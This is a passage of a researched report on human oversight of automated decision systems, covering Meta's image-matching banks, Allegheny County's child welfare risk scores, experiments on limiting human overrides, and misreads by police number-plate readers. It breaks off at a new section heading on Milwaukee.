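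Meta would not let the Board publish how many posts Meta had removed because of the cartoon, as it was concerned that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board could say only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size.

### What Meta had carried out by 2026

By the end of 2024, Meta had built a tool that detects when a banked image is matching many harmless posts. The tool pauses further action until someone reviews the image, which Meta expected its teams to do within 36 hours.

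A year later Meta described a stricter rule. If the review is not finished within the target time, Meta permanently suspends enforcement against that image. This rule would have stopped the removals in 2022, which continued when nobody acted on the alert. But it also means a banned image could stay up because a review team was busy, and that risk is greatest when an image is spreading fast.

The tool responds to a high volume of matches, so it may still miss a wrongly banked image that few people post. The tool is also hard for outsiders to check. In its recommendation on time limits, the Board had asked for a target time and a year of data on how well Meta was meeting it. Meta marked the recommendation as complete after giving the Board a confidential document on the procedure. Meta's report mentions the document but not the data. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our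 Recommendations* has a separate category for changes that Meta reports without publishing information to demonstrate them.

According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta has also put more money into Dynamic Multi-Review, the procedure that failed to keep the cartoon out of the bank.

The repair did not extend to other lists that Meta uses in a similar way. In 2025, the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* dealt with symbols that hate groups use but that also have innocent meanings. The Board asked Meta to build a similar warning system for its list of banned symbols. In June 2026, Meta's status table, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still listed that request as "Assessing Feasibility".

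Meta has not reversed its refusal to publish error rates for the banks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent. That figure covers only one country and combines all methods of enforcement, so it does not show how many wrong labels remain in the banks or whether users in Colombia are any safer from them.

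### Who was responsible inside one company

Meta built and ran the banks and decided the appeals. Seen from outside, it was responsible for the whole error because it was both developer and deployer. Within the company, responsibility shifted as the case went on.

The reviewers who added the cartoon to the bank caused the first wrongful removals. But people who judge so many images will sometimes be wrong, and the banks' designers had to plan for that. The Oversight Board mostly criticised the design, which turned one mistaken judgement into the automatic removal of every copy. It also suggested that Meta consider adding reviewers and giving them more training and time.

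Once the alert had gone out, Meta had evidence that the label was wrong and could have deleted it in minutes. Responsibility for later removals lies less with the reviewers who made the mistake than with whoever should have made sure that alerts led to reviews. That was probably a manager more than any one engineer, since Meta could not tell the Board when it would have dealt with the alert.

Unlike the warehouse worker and the developer's engineers, Meta's staff all worked within one company's systems, yet the information still got stuck between teams.

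Sharing a bank among several companies could further divide responsibility for errors. Meta belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share a database that, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, contains hashes of about 320,000 images and videos. The cartoon probably would not have qualified for it. But if one member added a harmless image by mistake, another member could remove its own users' posts because of that label. The second company would then receive the appeals, and unless it reported the results back, the company that made the mistake might never learn of it.

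## Child welfare staff in Allegheny County and the miscalculated risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of physical or sexual abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate others, including reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. They can "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or screen it out. A needless investigation can end in the removal of a child, and wrongly screening out a report may leave a child in danger.

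Since August 2016, a machine learning system called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given hotline staff a risk score for most reports. The county later discovered that faulty data had distorted many of the scores. Staff could set aside a wrong score before it affected a family if they had reason to doubt it, whereas reviewers on Facebook reversed wrong removals only after users appealed.

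### How the tool scores a report

The county hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to build the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. This makes the team the developer and the county the deployer.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018. Its two models drew on records of earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation and mental health care. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would have to leave home within two years. The re-referral model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened out the first report. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with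 20 the highest risk. Each score covers 5 per cent of the children's records.

Staff saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report. Suppose a report named two siblings. If the placement model gave them 9 and 6, and the re-referral model gave them 14 and 10, the screen showed 14.

If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report. The re-referral score didn't count towards the flag, so a family could have a displayed score of 19 and no flag.

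According to Fortune (2023), the county has maintained that hotline workers can always override the tool. Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, argued that an investigation is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. Both descriptions fit the rule, and which is more accurate depends on how often staff and supervisors stop a flagged report from being investigated.

### Zeros in place of family histories

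For each report, the software queried the county's databases and passed the results to the models. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of these live queries wrongly returned zeros. A family with four earlier reports, for example, might receive a score that would be reasonable for a family with none.

The researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a fuller analysis also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, counted 10,946 reports in which staff saw a score and had a choice. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent of them, too high in 24 per cent and right in 22 per cent. Most errors were small, and only about 10 per cent exceeded five points. Some differences had causes other than miscalculation. For example, the county might later learn that a different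 adult was the suspected abuser, which would change the recalculated score.

The flags were much less reliable than the scores:

| | Flag due on corrected data | Flag not due |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag displayed** | 891 | 41 |
| **No flag displayed** | 1,958 | 8,056 |

Because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag (69 per cent) did not, so a single worker could screen out any of them without the safeguard of asking a supervisor. A separate problem made newborns' scores appear as 0 until the end of November 2016.

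### How staff responded to the wrong scores

The 2020 study covered 11,802 reports and decisions up to December 2017. Staff paid attention to the tool. Before launch, they screened in 58 per cent of the reports that the tool would have flagged with correct data. After launch, they screened in 71 per cent of such reports, although the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

But staff did not always follow the flag. They screened in 66 per cent of the reports that displayed one, and 57 per cent of those that displayed one by mistake. The 57 per cent figure probably rests on only a few dozen reports, since the 2022 analysis, which used a slightly different sample, found 41 such reports. With 41 reports, chance alone could move the figure by about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap is weak evidence that staff could recognise a wrong flag.

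The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger because there were thousands of them. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, staff screened in high-risk reports about as often as when the flag appeared.

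The investigations suggest that these decisions were sensible. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to open a case, which the county calls accepting the family for service. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 per cent of the rest. Across all investigated reports, the share accepted rose from 18 per cent before launch to 21 per cent after, and the share that staff connected to an existing case rose from 19 to 23 per cent.

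After adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker, Fogliato and colleagues again found that staff caught many scores that were too low. But the odds that staff would screen in a report with a wrong flag were about 2.4 times those for a similar report without one, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance. Still, they are possible signs of automation bias. Staff may have investigated some families because of wrong flags, even if they followed those flags less often than correct ones.

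### Independent information

The researchers' main explanation is that staff could use information other than the score. They had the details of the call, which the first version of the tool did not use, and they could open the family's records in the county's data system. The live queries sent zeros to the model, but the records were intact. A worker who saw a score of 12 could read the file and find the four earlier reports.

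Staff need that access to make useful overrides. If their screens had relied on the same queries as the model, the records would have appeared to confirm the low score, and only the call would have contradicted it. The UK regulator's doubts about reviewers who see only the system's data apply here too, with the qualification that staff and the model can use the same facts as long as a fault in how one retrieves them doesn't affect the other.

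Access to the records helps only staff who can interpret them, and many of the staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after launch would do as well. The question matters more now, because a worker hired in 2017 could have worked with the score for nine years.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker who knew the family would have noticed that the list wrongly showed no earlier reports. But staff might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the files.

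The order in which people receive information may also matter. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool, where one worker read the full account of the call aloud before anybody consulted the score. Workers could therefore form a view of the report first.

Evidence from Douglas County, Colorado, where staff also use risk scores, suggests a less flattering explanation for the Allegheny results. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or low ones. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, and explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context.

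If the Allegheny staff did the same, they would have screened in many families whose scores of 11 to 15 were too low without noticing an error. The children would be just as well protected, but the result would show that staff made good decisions without the score, not that they could recognize a wrong one. It would also give little reason to expect people to catch errors in a system they rely on heavily, and staff in several experiments in other kinds of work did worse.

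### What "correct" means in the study

The study examined past staff decisions, and the errors were not randomly assigned to families. The size of the error depended partly on the family, because values wrongly set to zero change a score most when a family has a long history. Families with scores that were too low may therefore have been at greater risk than others with the same recalculated score. The researchers also could not reproduce the fault, so they could not test how staff would have treated the same kinds of reports before launch.

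In this research, a "correct" score mostly means the score the model would have produced from corrected data. It may still be wrong about the family. A child with a recalculated score of 19 may be safe, in which case a worker who screens out the report has disagreed with the model but has not made a mistake.

Acceptance for service is a better check because it follows a visit. But it is recorded only for families whom staff screened in, so it can't show whether they wrongly screened out other children. The social workers who make the visits are supposed to judge independently of the tool, and Fortune reported that the county does not allow them to know the score. That rule may not always be followed, because a caseworker told one couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," according to their lawyer's account in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect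 case assessments?*

A deeper problem is that the placement model was trained on the authorities' decisions to remove children, not on a direct measure of harm. If the authorities have removed children from some groups too readily, the model will learn to give those groups high scores. Yet the county's web page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern and checked the second version against hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for high-risk children as for other children in the data. As a control, they looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict, and they report no strong link. For non-Black children, however, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer, close to the 1.89 for injuries, so the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent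 hospital use.

### Who controlled each source of error

The fault in the live queries was only one way in which the county could reach a wrong decision:

| Source | Possible error | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A high score for a safe child, even on correct data | The research team, using the county's data |
| Data feed | Zeros in place of a family's history | Mainly the county, which ran the data warehouse |
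| Screening rule | A flag on the whole family because of one child's score | The county, which set the policy for flagged reports |
| Staff | Following a wrong flag, or dismissing a correct one | Hotline workers and supervisors, whom the county trained and managed |

It is least clear who was responsible for the data feed. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) explains that the developer's team built the models from the county's data warehouse and case management system, but neither override study identifies who wrote the faulty queries. If the research team wrote them, it shares the blame for the zeros. The county was still best placed to compare the live inputs with its own records, and a routine comparison would probably have exposed the fault early. The staff's overrides did not repair the queries.

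If a worker saw a score of 12 that should have been 18 and screened out the report, and the child later came to harm, most of the responsibility would fall on whoever built and checked the data feed. Blaming the model would be unfair, because it would have flagged the report if given correct data. The worker could have read the file, but the low score was falsely reassuring and bypassed the supervisor's review that might have caught the mistake. An investigator could establish that the feed was at fault only if the county had kept the score the worker saw, because a recalculation today would give 18.

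The screening rule can cause errors even when every score is right. By design, 15 per cent of children's records score 18 or more, but the rule flags a whole family if one child scores that high. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applied the rule to data from 2010 to 2014 in an analysis published by the ACLU of Florida. The rule would have labelled about 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

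Staff decisions narrowed the racial gap compared with what the tool would have produced alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises earlier research as showing that workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues give a more modest account:

| | Reports involving Black children that staff or tool would screen in | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
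| Staff before launch | 68% | 59% |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% |
| Tool alone, at the same overall rate | 66% | 51% |

The gap was nine percentage points both before and after launch, so the staff prevented the tool from widening it but did not reduce it. The difference came from the other information they used, not from overriding scores more readily for one group.

### The tool since 2018

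The second version dropped the re-referral model. High scores on it could reflect custody disputes, in which relatives make repeated calls about the same issue, and it tended to overrepresent Black children. The developers also removed public benefit records and most of the mental health data, because the county's current records no longer matched those used to build the model. This repair for dataset shift required the developers and the county to work together. The developers also added birth records and the type of allegation. Including the allegation type may improve the scores, but it makes the call a less independent check on them.

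The override rule also changed. A family now gets a high-risk label if its highest score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, which covers 24 per cent of reports. A supervisor who wants to screen out one of these reports must justify it in writing. The tool recommends screening out another 4 per cent of reports, where the scores are below 11 and every child is at least 12. The second version's AUC is 0.76, and it ranks non-Black children slightly more accurately (0.77) than Black children (0.74). The first version's published AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 was too high because the developers had allowed some siblings to be split between the training and test data.

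Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a later evaluation by Stanford researchers, which compared reports from before the tool with reports from October 2019 to March 2021. Staff had become more likely to investigate high-risk children and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. The racial gap shrank by 32 per cent in investigations, which was not statistically significant, and by 92 per cent in opened cases, which was. These figures are more favourable than the 2022 study's, but they come from a later version of the tool and a period that included other policy changes and the Covid-19 pandemic. They also don't measure whether staff still catch wrong scores.

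The couple's lawyer told the ABA Journal that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation in February 2023 into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people. The department declined to comment. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replied to critics that parents' mental health and drug use are relevant to a child's safety, and that the score is only advisory. In late October 2026, the county still described the tool on its website as part of its screening process.

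## Experiments on human overrides in restocking, marking and prediction

Allegheny County let every hotline worker override the tool's advice, so nobody could compare their decisions with those of similar workers who had to follow it. Experimenters can make that comparison by randomly choosing who may change a system's output. In several such experiments, people who could change the output freely made the results worse, and limiting what they could change prevented some of the damage.

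### A limit of two changes per vending machine

Many office buildings in China have unstaffed cabinets that sell drinks, snacks and instant noodles. KrASIA's *Smart vending cabinets bring a fresh face to retail in China* describes how one operator, Feng'E Zushi, restocks them. Software predicts sales from past data and decides in advance what each cabinet should hold, so delivery staff don't decide on the spot. The article adds that the software inevitably lacks some facts. A worker might know, for instance, that half an office will be away next week.

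In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much freedom workers should have to override an algorithm that decides how much of each product to restock. Their experiment involved 553 workers at a major Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells about 4,000 products. The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first could not change the algorithm's decisions, the second could change them freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

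| Workers' freedom | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

Workers who could override the algorithm freely removed about 20 of every 1,000 items it would have kept in the machines. Lower stock ties up less money and leaves less food to go out of date, but it can also leave machines without items that customers want, and the retailer lost about 12 of every 1,000 sales. Workers whose overrides were limited achieved two-thirds of the saving without losing sales.

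The limit acted as a filter because workers had to choose which changes to make, and no software judged their choices. Suppose a worker wants to cut five products in one cabinet, two because a receptionist mentioned absences next week and three on hunches. A sensible worker limited to two changes would drop the hunches. Zhao and colleagues report that workers under the limit did pick better products to change. The gains were largest among experienced workers, and for products that carried high incentives or whose sales were still growing. An algorithm has less sales history for a new product, which may be why workers had more to add there.

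The experiment tested only one limit, so it can't show whether one change or four would work better. The limit also applied only to reductions, and workers may be better or worse at spotting a machine that needs more stock. The researchers only simulated a personalised version of the policy, which they calculated would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent.

Managers' changes seem to have been more useful in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, a 2025 study of a chain that gave some of its shops a system for recommending orders. Service levels in those shops improved by 2.9 per cent without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5 per cent less time on ordering. According to the study, managers often adjusted the recommendations for popular items, and their discretion complemented the system. But the figures compare shops with and without the system, so they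 don't isolate the effect of the managers' changes.

### How many correct outputs a reviewer can reverse

An override is useful if it corrects a wrong output and harmful if it reverses a correct one. If a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and a reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 errors, the review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than 60 correct outputs. At exactly 60, accuracy is unchanged, and above 60 it falls.

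Sixty is 6.7 per cent of the 900 correct outputs. Even a reviewer who catches every error must reverse fewer than 100 correct outputs, or 11 per cent, for the review to help. In general, if the system is right with probability p and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, the review helps only if the reviewer reverses a share of the correct outputs smaller than c × (1 − p) / p.

The margin shrinks quickly as the system improves. For a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors:

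| System's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | Correct outputs | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can reverse before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 of 200 | 800 | 15% |
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 6 of 10 | 990 | 0.6% |

An update that makes a system more accurate can turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of correct outputs. If the system is 90 per cent accurate, the review adds 60 right answers per 1,000 outputs and removes 45, a gain of 15. If the developer then raises accuracy to 99 per cent and the reviewer's habits stay the same, the review adds 6 right answers and removes about 50. The deployer would do better to tell the reviewer about the improvement or end the review.

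With yes-or-no decisions, human review improves the results whenever more than half of the overrides are right. A deployer can estimate that share by rechecking a random sample of the overrides, without knowing the system's accuracy.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, but often they aren't. If a smashed delivery costs the warehouse ten times as much as a needless delay, a worker can pull nine sound parcels off the belt for every smashed one and still save money. Reviewing also takes paid time, so an override policy that only just breaks even on accuracy wastes wages.

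Reviewers are more likely to stay within the margin when they know something the system doesn't. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a theoretical study of when people improve an algorithm's decisions, cites earlier work to note that human adjustments can improve a forecast if the forecast is deficient or the person has important knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Both conditions held for the Allegheny staff.

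### More use of the algorithm and less accuracy

The participants in Sele and Chugunova's (2024) experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*, had no such knowledge. They predicted American high school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as family background, favourite subject and region, and an estimate from either a statistical model that used the same facts or another person. The researchers chose the estimates so that those from the two sources were almost identical, and told participants that both sources were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles.

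Of the 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 could adjust it. Each predicted the results of 20 students and chose between the model and the person four times. Those who could not adjust the estimate chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Being allowed to adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points, but also raised the average prediction error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

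The two effects are compatible because they have different causes. People are more willing to use a system if they can correct it, whether or not they correct it well. In this experiment, being allowed to make adjustments also made participants more confident in their predictions. But adjustments improve accuracy only if they correct real errors, and participants had little way to tell where the errors were. They received no feedback and had only the facts the model had already used.

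Even random adjustments would make the estimates less accurate, because on average they increase small errors and leave large ones unchanged. Suppose a participant tosses a coin to decide whether to move each estimate up or down by 7 percentiles. An estimate that was off by 20 percentiles ends up off by 13 or 27, which still averages 20. An estimate that was off by only 2 ends up off by 5 or 9, an average of 7.

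The real participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, although they could have accepted the answer already filled in on the screen. They were slightly less likely to change the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles out, than the others (60 against 64 per cent), and when they did change them, they moved them less. A likely reason is that the largest errors concern students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggest, so participants who could spot an odd-looking estimate saw nothing odd in these estimates.

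Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on what people would use instead. In the experiment the alternative was equally good, so choosing the model more often brought no benefit. If everyone who turned down the model relied on a worse source, then on the experiment's figures the extra use of the model would make up for the poorer predictions only if that source was wrong by more than about 24 percentiles on average. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova say that the trade-off is likely to depend on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can understand the system's inputs. They did not test expert reviewers or people with extra information.

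When asked how often a person should stay involved in important automated decisions, participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). European law requires such involvement in some cases.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Experts do not always correct an error they can see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work in their own subject. Each piece came with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right mark.

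The researchers told teachers at random that either a colleague or an AI system had given a student's work a 5. They also varied the work at random, so that the 5 was either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too generous (it deserved 2). The mark was three points out in all four conditions. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the right one.

| | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label | Difference after adjustment |
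|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 more with the AI label |
| Mark too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | Not statistically significant |

When a mark was too harsh, the error that remained after teachers corrected it was 22 per cent larger if they thought the mark came from an AI. The difference was about a third of a point out of ten, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Under either label, the remaining error was much larger than this difference. Despite the checklist, teachers removed only about half of the error in harsh marks and rather less of it in generous ones.

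Teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI mark work. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent, and they attribute most of the effect to teachers' beliefs about its ability. This explanation is weaker than the main result because teachers answered the questions about ability only after marking the work, and on average they still rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

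The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, and was close to zero among other teachers. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but a deployer has no reason from these results to assume that staff who know technology well will make the best reviewers.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment measured how well teachers corrected errors but not how often they would have changed a correct mark. A school would need to know both to judge whether its teachers' review did more good than harm. Each teacher saw one mark, no real student's result depended on it, and the reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity. Teachers who mark thirty essays in an evening may be more careful because the marks count, or less careful because they are tired.

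### Choosing which overrides to accept

An organisation can accept every override, as Allegheny County did for most reports, or filter them. The vending retailer filtered overrides by number. Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, tested a filter based on software forecasts.

Zalando's pricing algorithm uses demand forecasts to choose a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override it with a deeper discount, which then applies in every country. They may know about a new trend that the sales data don't yet show, but a single discount for all of Europe ignores differences between markets. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked the managers' changes by comparing the software's forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price with its forecast at the algorithm's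 price.

In their first experiment, they took the lower half of this ranking, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and randomly blocked some of the changes for 15 days. Blocking them raised prices by 30 per cent and cut sales by 65 per cent, but increased profit by 237 per cent. The increase is so large partly because profits were low to begin with. In one half of the sample, the products would on average have lost money at the managers' prices.

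The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every change in the treatment group. On the products that managers had repriced, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the changes reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, but that result was not statistically significant.

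Zalando's own forecasts could identify cases in which a person had outperformed its pricing algorithm. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the algorithm works within safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week, that managers can exceed. The forecasts can therefore favour a price that the algorithm was not allowed to set.

Such a filter may reject a good change when a manager has spotted a trend that the forecasts miss, because the forecasts will then undervalue the manager's price. A limit on the number of changes avoids this problem, because the worker decides which changes matter most. Zalando's managers didn't know about the first experiment, and if they learned that software was blocking half of their changes, they might propose bigger discounts or stop trying. Two weeks may also be too short to show the benefit of clearing surplus stock before the end of a season.

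Both filters suit systems whose errors are fairly rare. In Allegheny County, faulty data distorted most of the scores, and a limit on overrides would have forced staff to accept many of the distorted ones. An organisation that restricts overrides needs a way to lift the restriction quickly when the system breaks down. A sudden rise in attempted overrides is a useful sign of a breakdown.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

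When people change too little, as the Greek teachers did, rather than too much, which filters address, an organisation can ask for their own answer before showing them the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their judgement. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before judging.

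A teacher who has already written down an 8 is less likely to accept a 5, though Goulas and colleagues did not test this order. The method requires somebody to judge every case in full, which takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. It also doesn't settle what should happen when the person and the system disagree. If the person always makes the final decision, people in situations like that of Sele and Chugunova's participants would still replace good estimates with worse ones.

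In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a 2026 experiment on a classification task, 93 per cent of participants who were warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who were not warned. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Noticing that a system makes mistakes is also easier than knowing which outputs to change.

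### Whether the worker or the rule is to blame

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned workers to override vending machine orders either freely or within a limit. The two groups should therefore have been equally skilled, but only the group without a limit lost sales. This suggests that when a machine sells out because a worker cut the order, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the rule on overrides, usually the deployer.

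The developer can also be blamed unfairly when a vending machine sells out, because the forecast looks wrong unless the retailer has recorded both the quantity the algorithm recommended and the quantity the worker chose. Asking reviewers for their judgement before they see the system's answer produces a similar record. It shows whether a reviewer made the mistake alone or abandoned a correct answer after seeing the system's.

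If a worker cuts an order from eight sandwiches to five and all five sell, even good records don't show whether anyone wanted a sixth. To find out, the retailer can reject a random selection of the changes workers request, as Zalando did with its prices, and compare sales under the algorithm's quantities with sales under the workers' quantities.

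## Police number-plate readers, misread plates and outdated lists

In the restocking and marking experiments, a bad or missed override led to a lost sale or a few lost marks. When police officers fail to override a wrong alert from a number-plate reader, they may stop an innocent driver at gunpoint. Some wrong alerts come from an outdated list of wanted cars, and officers can't catch these by comparing the plate with the alert, because the two match.

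### How a plate becomes an alert

A number-plate reader is a camera on a pole or police car, connected to software. The camera photographs each passing plate, and a model converts the picture into letters and digits. The software looks for those characters on a list of wanted vehicles and, if it finds them, sends an officer an alert with the photograph. The list is separate from the model. Police add a car when its owner reports it stolen or when detectives connect it with a crime, and they should remove it once they have recovered it or ruled it out.

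A false alert can come from a misread plate or an outdated list. If the model misreads a character, it may match a plate that isn't on the list to one that is, and an officer who looks at the car can override the alert. If the model reads the plate correctly but police have left an old entry on the list, every camera that uses the list will keep flagging the car until somebody deletes the entry.

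False alerts from misreads can outnumber correct ones even when the model reads most plates correctly, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a town's cameras read a million plates, 50 of them on wanted cars. The model misreads 2 per cent, or 20,000 plates, and one misread in 200 matches a number on the wanted list. Officers then receive about 50 correct alerts and 100 false ones.

Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers are challenging two cities' use of readers in court. Some of the other seven may be plates that the camera missed, and most misread plates match nothing on the list. But in Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years about cars supposedly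 stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them, or about ten a week.

### Denise Green's Lexus

*Denise Green v. City and County of San Francis, et al* (Sessions, 2014), written for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is the leading American judgment on an unchecked misread. At about 11.15 pm on 30 March 2009, Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car fitted with a reader. The model read her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the list.

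The photograph was too blurred to read, and the two officers in the car already had a suspect in custody. One of them, Officer Esparza, radioed the plate number and described a dark Lexus. A dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted but said the plate belonged to a grey GMC truck.

Sergeant Kim, who was patrolling nearby, saw the Lexus and noticed that the first three characters matched. He followed it while waiting for other officers and stopped directly behind it at a red light, but he never read the whole plate. At least four officers then stopped Green at gunpoint. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and officers searched her and the car. He checked her actual plate number only after the searches, and found that nobody had reported the Lexus stolen. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

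San Francisco police had instructions to compare the plate with the alert by eye and confirm with the database that the number was wanted before acting on an alert. Nobody compared the plate with the alert. Esparza checked the database, but with the misread number, so the result could not directly reveal the misreading. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the full plate.

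Green sued the city, its police department and Kim. The judge ruled for them without a trial, finding that Kim had made a reasonable mistake in assuming that Esparza had looked at the plate. The appeal judges reversed that ruling in May 2014. The city accepted that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself give police the "reasonable suspicion" they need for a stop, so the dispute was over whose job it was to confirm the alert.

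Officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them. If Esparza had compared the plates and made a mistake, Kim could reasonably have relied on him. But Esparza never said he had compared them, and no department policy made the officer in the camera car responsible for doing so. The judges also thought the difference between a grey truck and a burgundy Lexus arguably called for another look. The city's lawyers replied that a thief might have put stolen plates on a different car. That is a fair point, but it was another reason for Kim to read the plate, because he could then have seen whether it was the stolen one or the camera had misread it.

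The judges held that a jury could reasonably find that Kim had broken the law, but they did not decide whether he had. They also refused to rule for Green without a trial. A written policy making the officers in the camera car responsible for the check would have strengthened Kim's defence, so much of the fault lies with the department, which told its officers to check but not which of them should do it. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco* also criticised the city for adopting readers without a formal policy requiring the operator to verify their readings.

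The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) reports that the city spent $500,000 to settle the lawsuits over the stop, but misdates the stop to 2014. Green, a driver for the city's transit system, needed counselling and missed several weeks of work, her lawyer said in ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*.

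Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, made much the same mistake on 11 February 2026. A Flock camera mistook a passing car's plate for that of a vehicle stolen in Little Rock. The plates differed only in the last letter, an X on the passing car and a Y on the stolen vehicle. The officer at the scene was expected to check the plate but did not notice the difference, Carscoops reported. Police handcuffed a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

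### An entry that Milwaukee police did not delete

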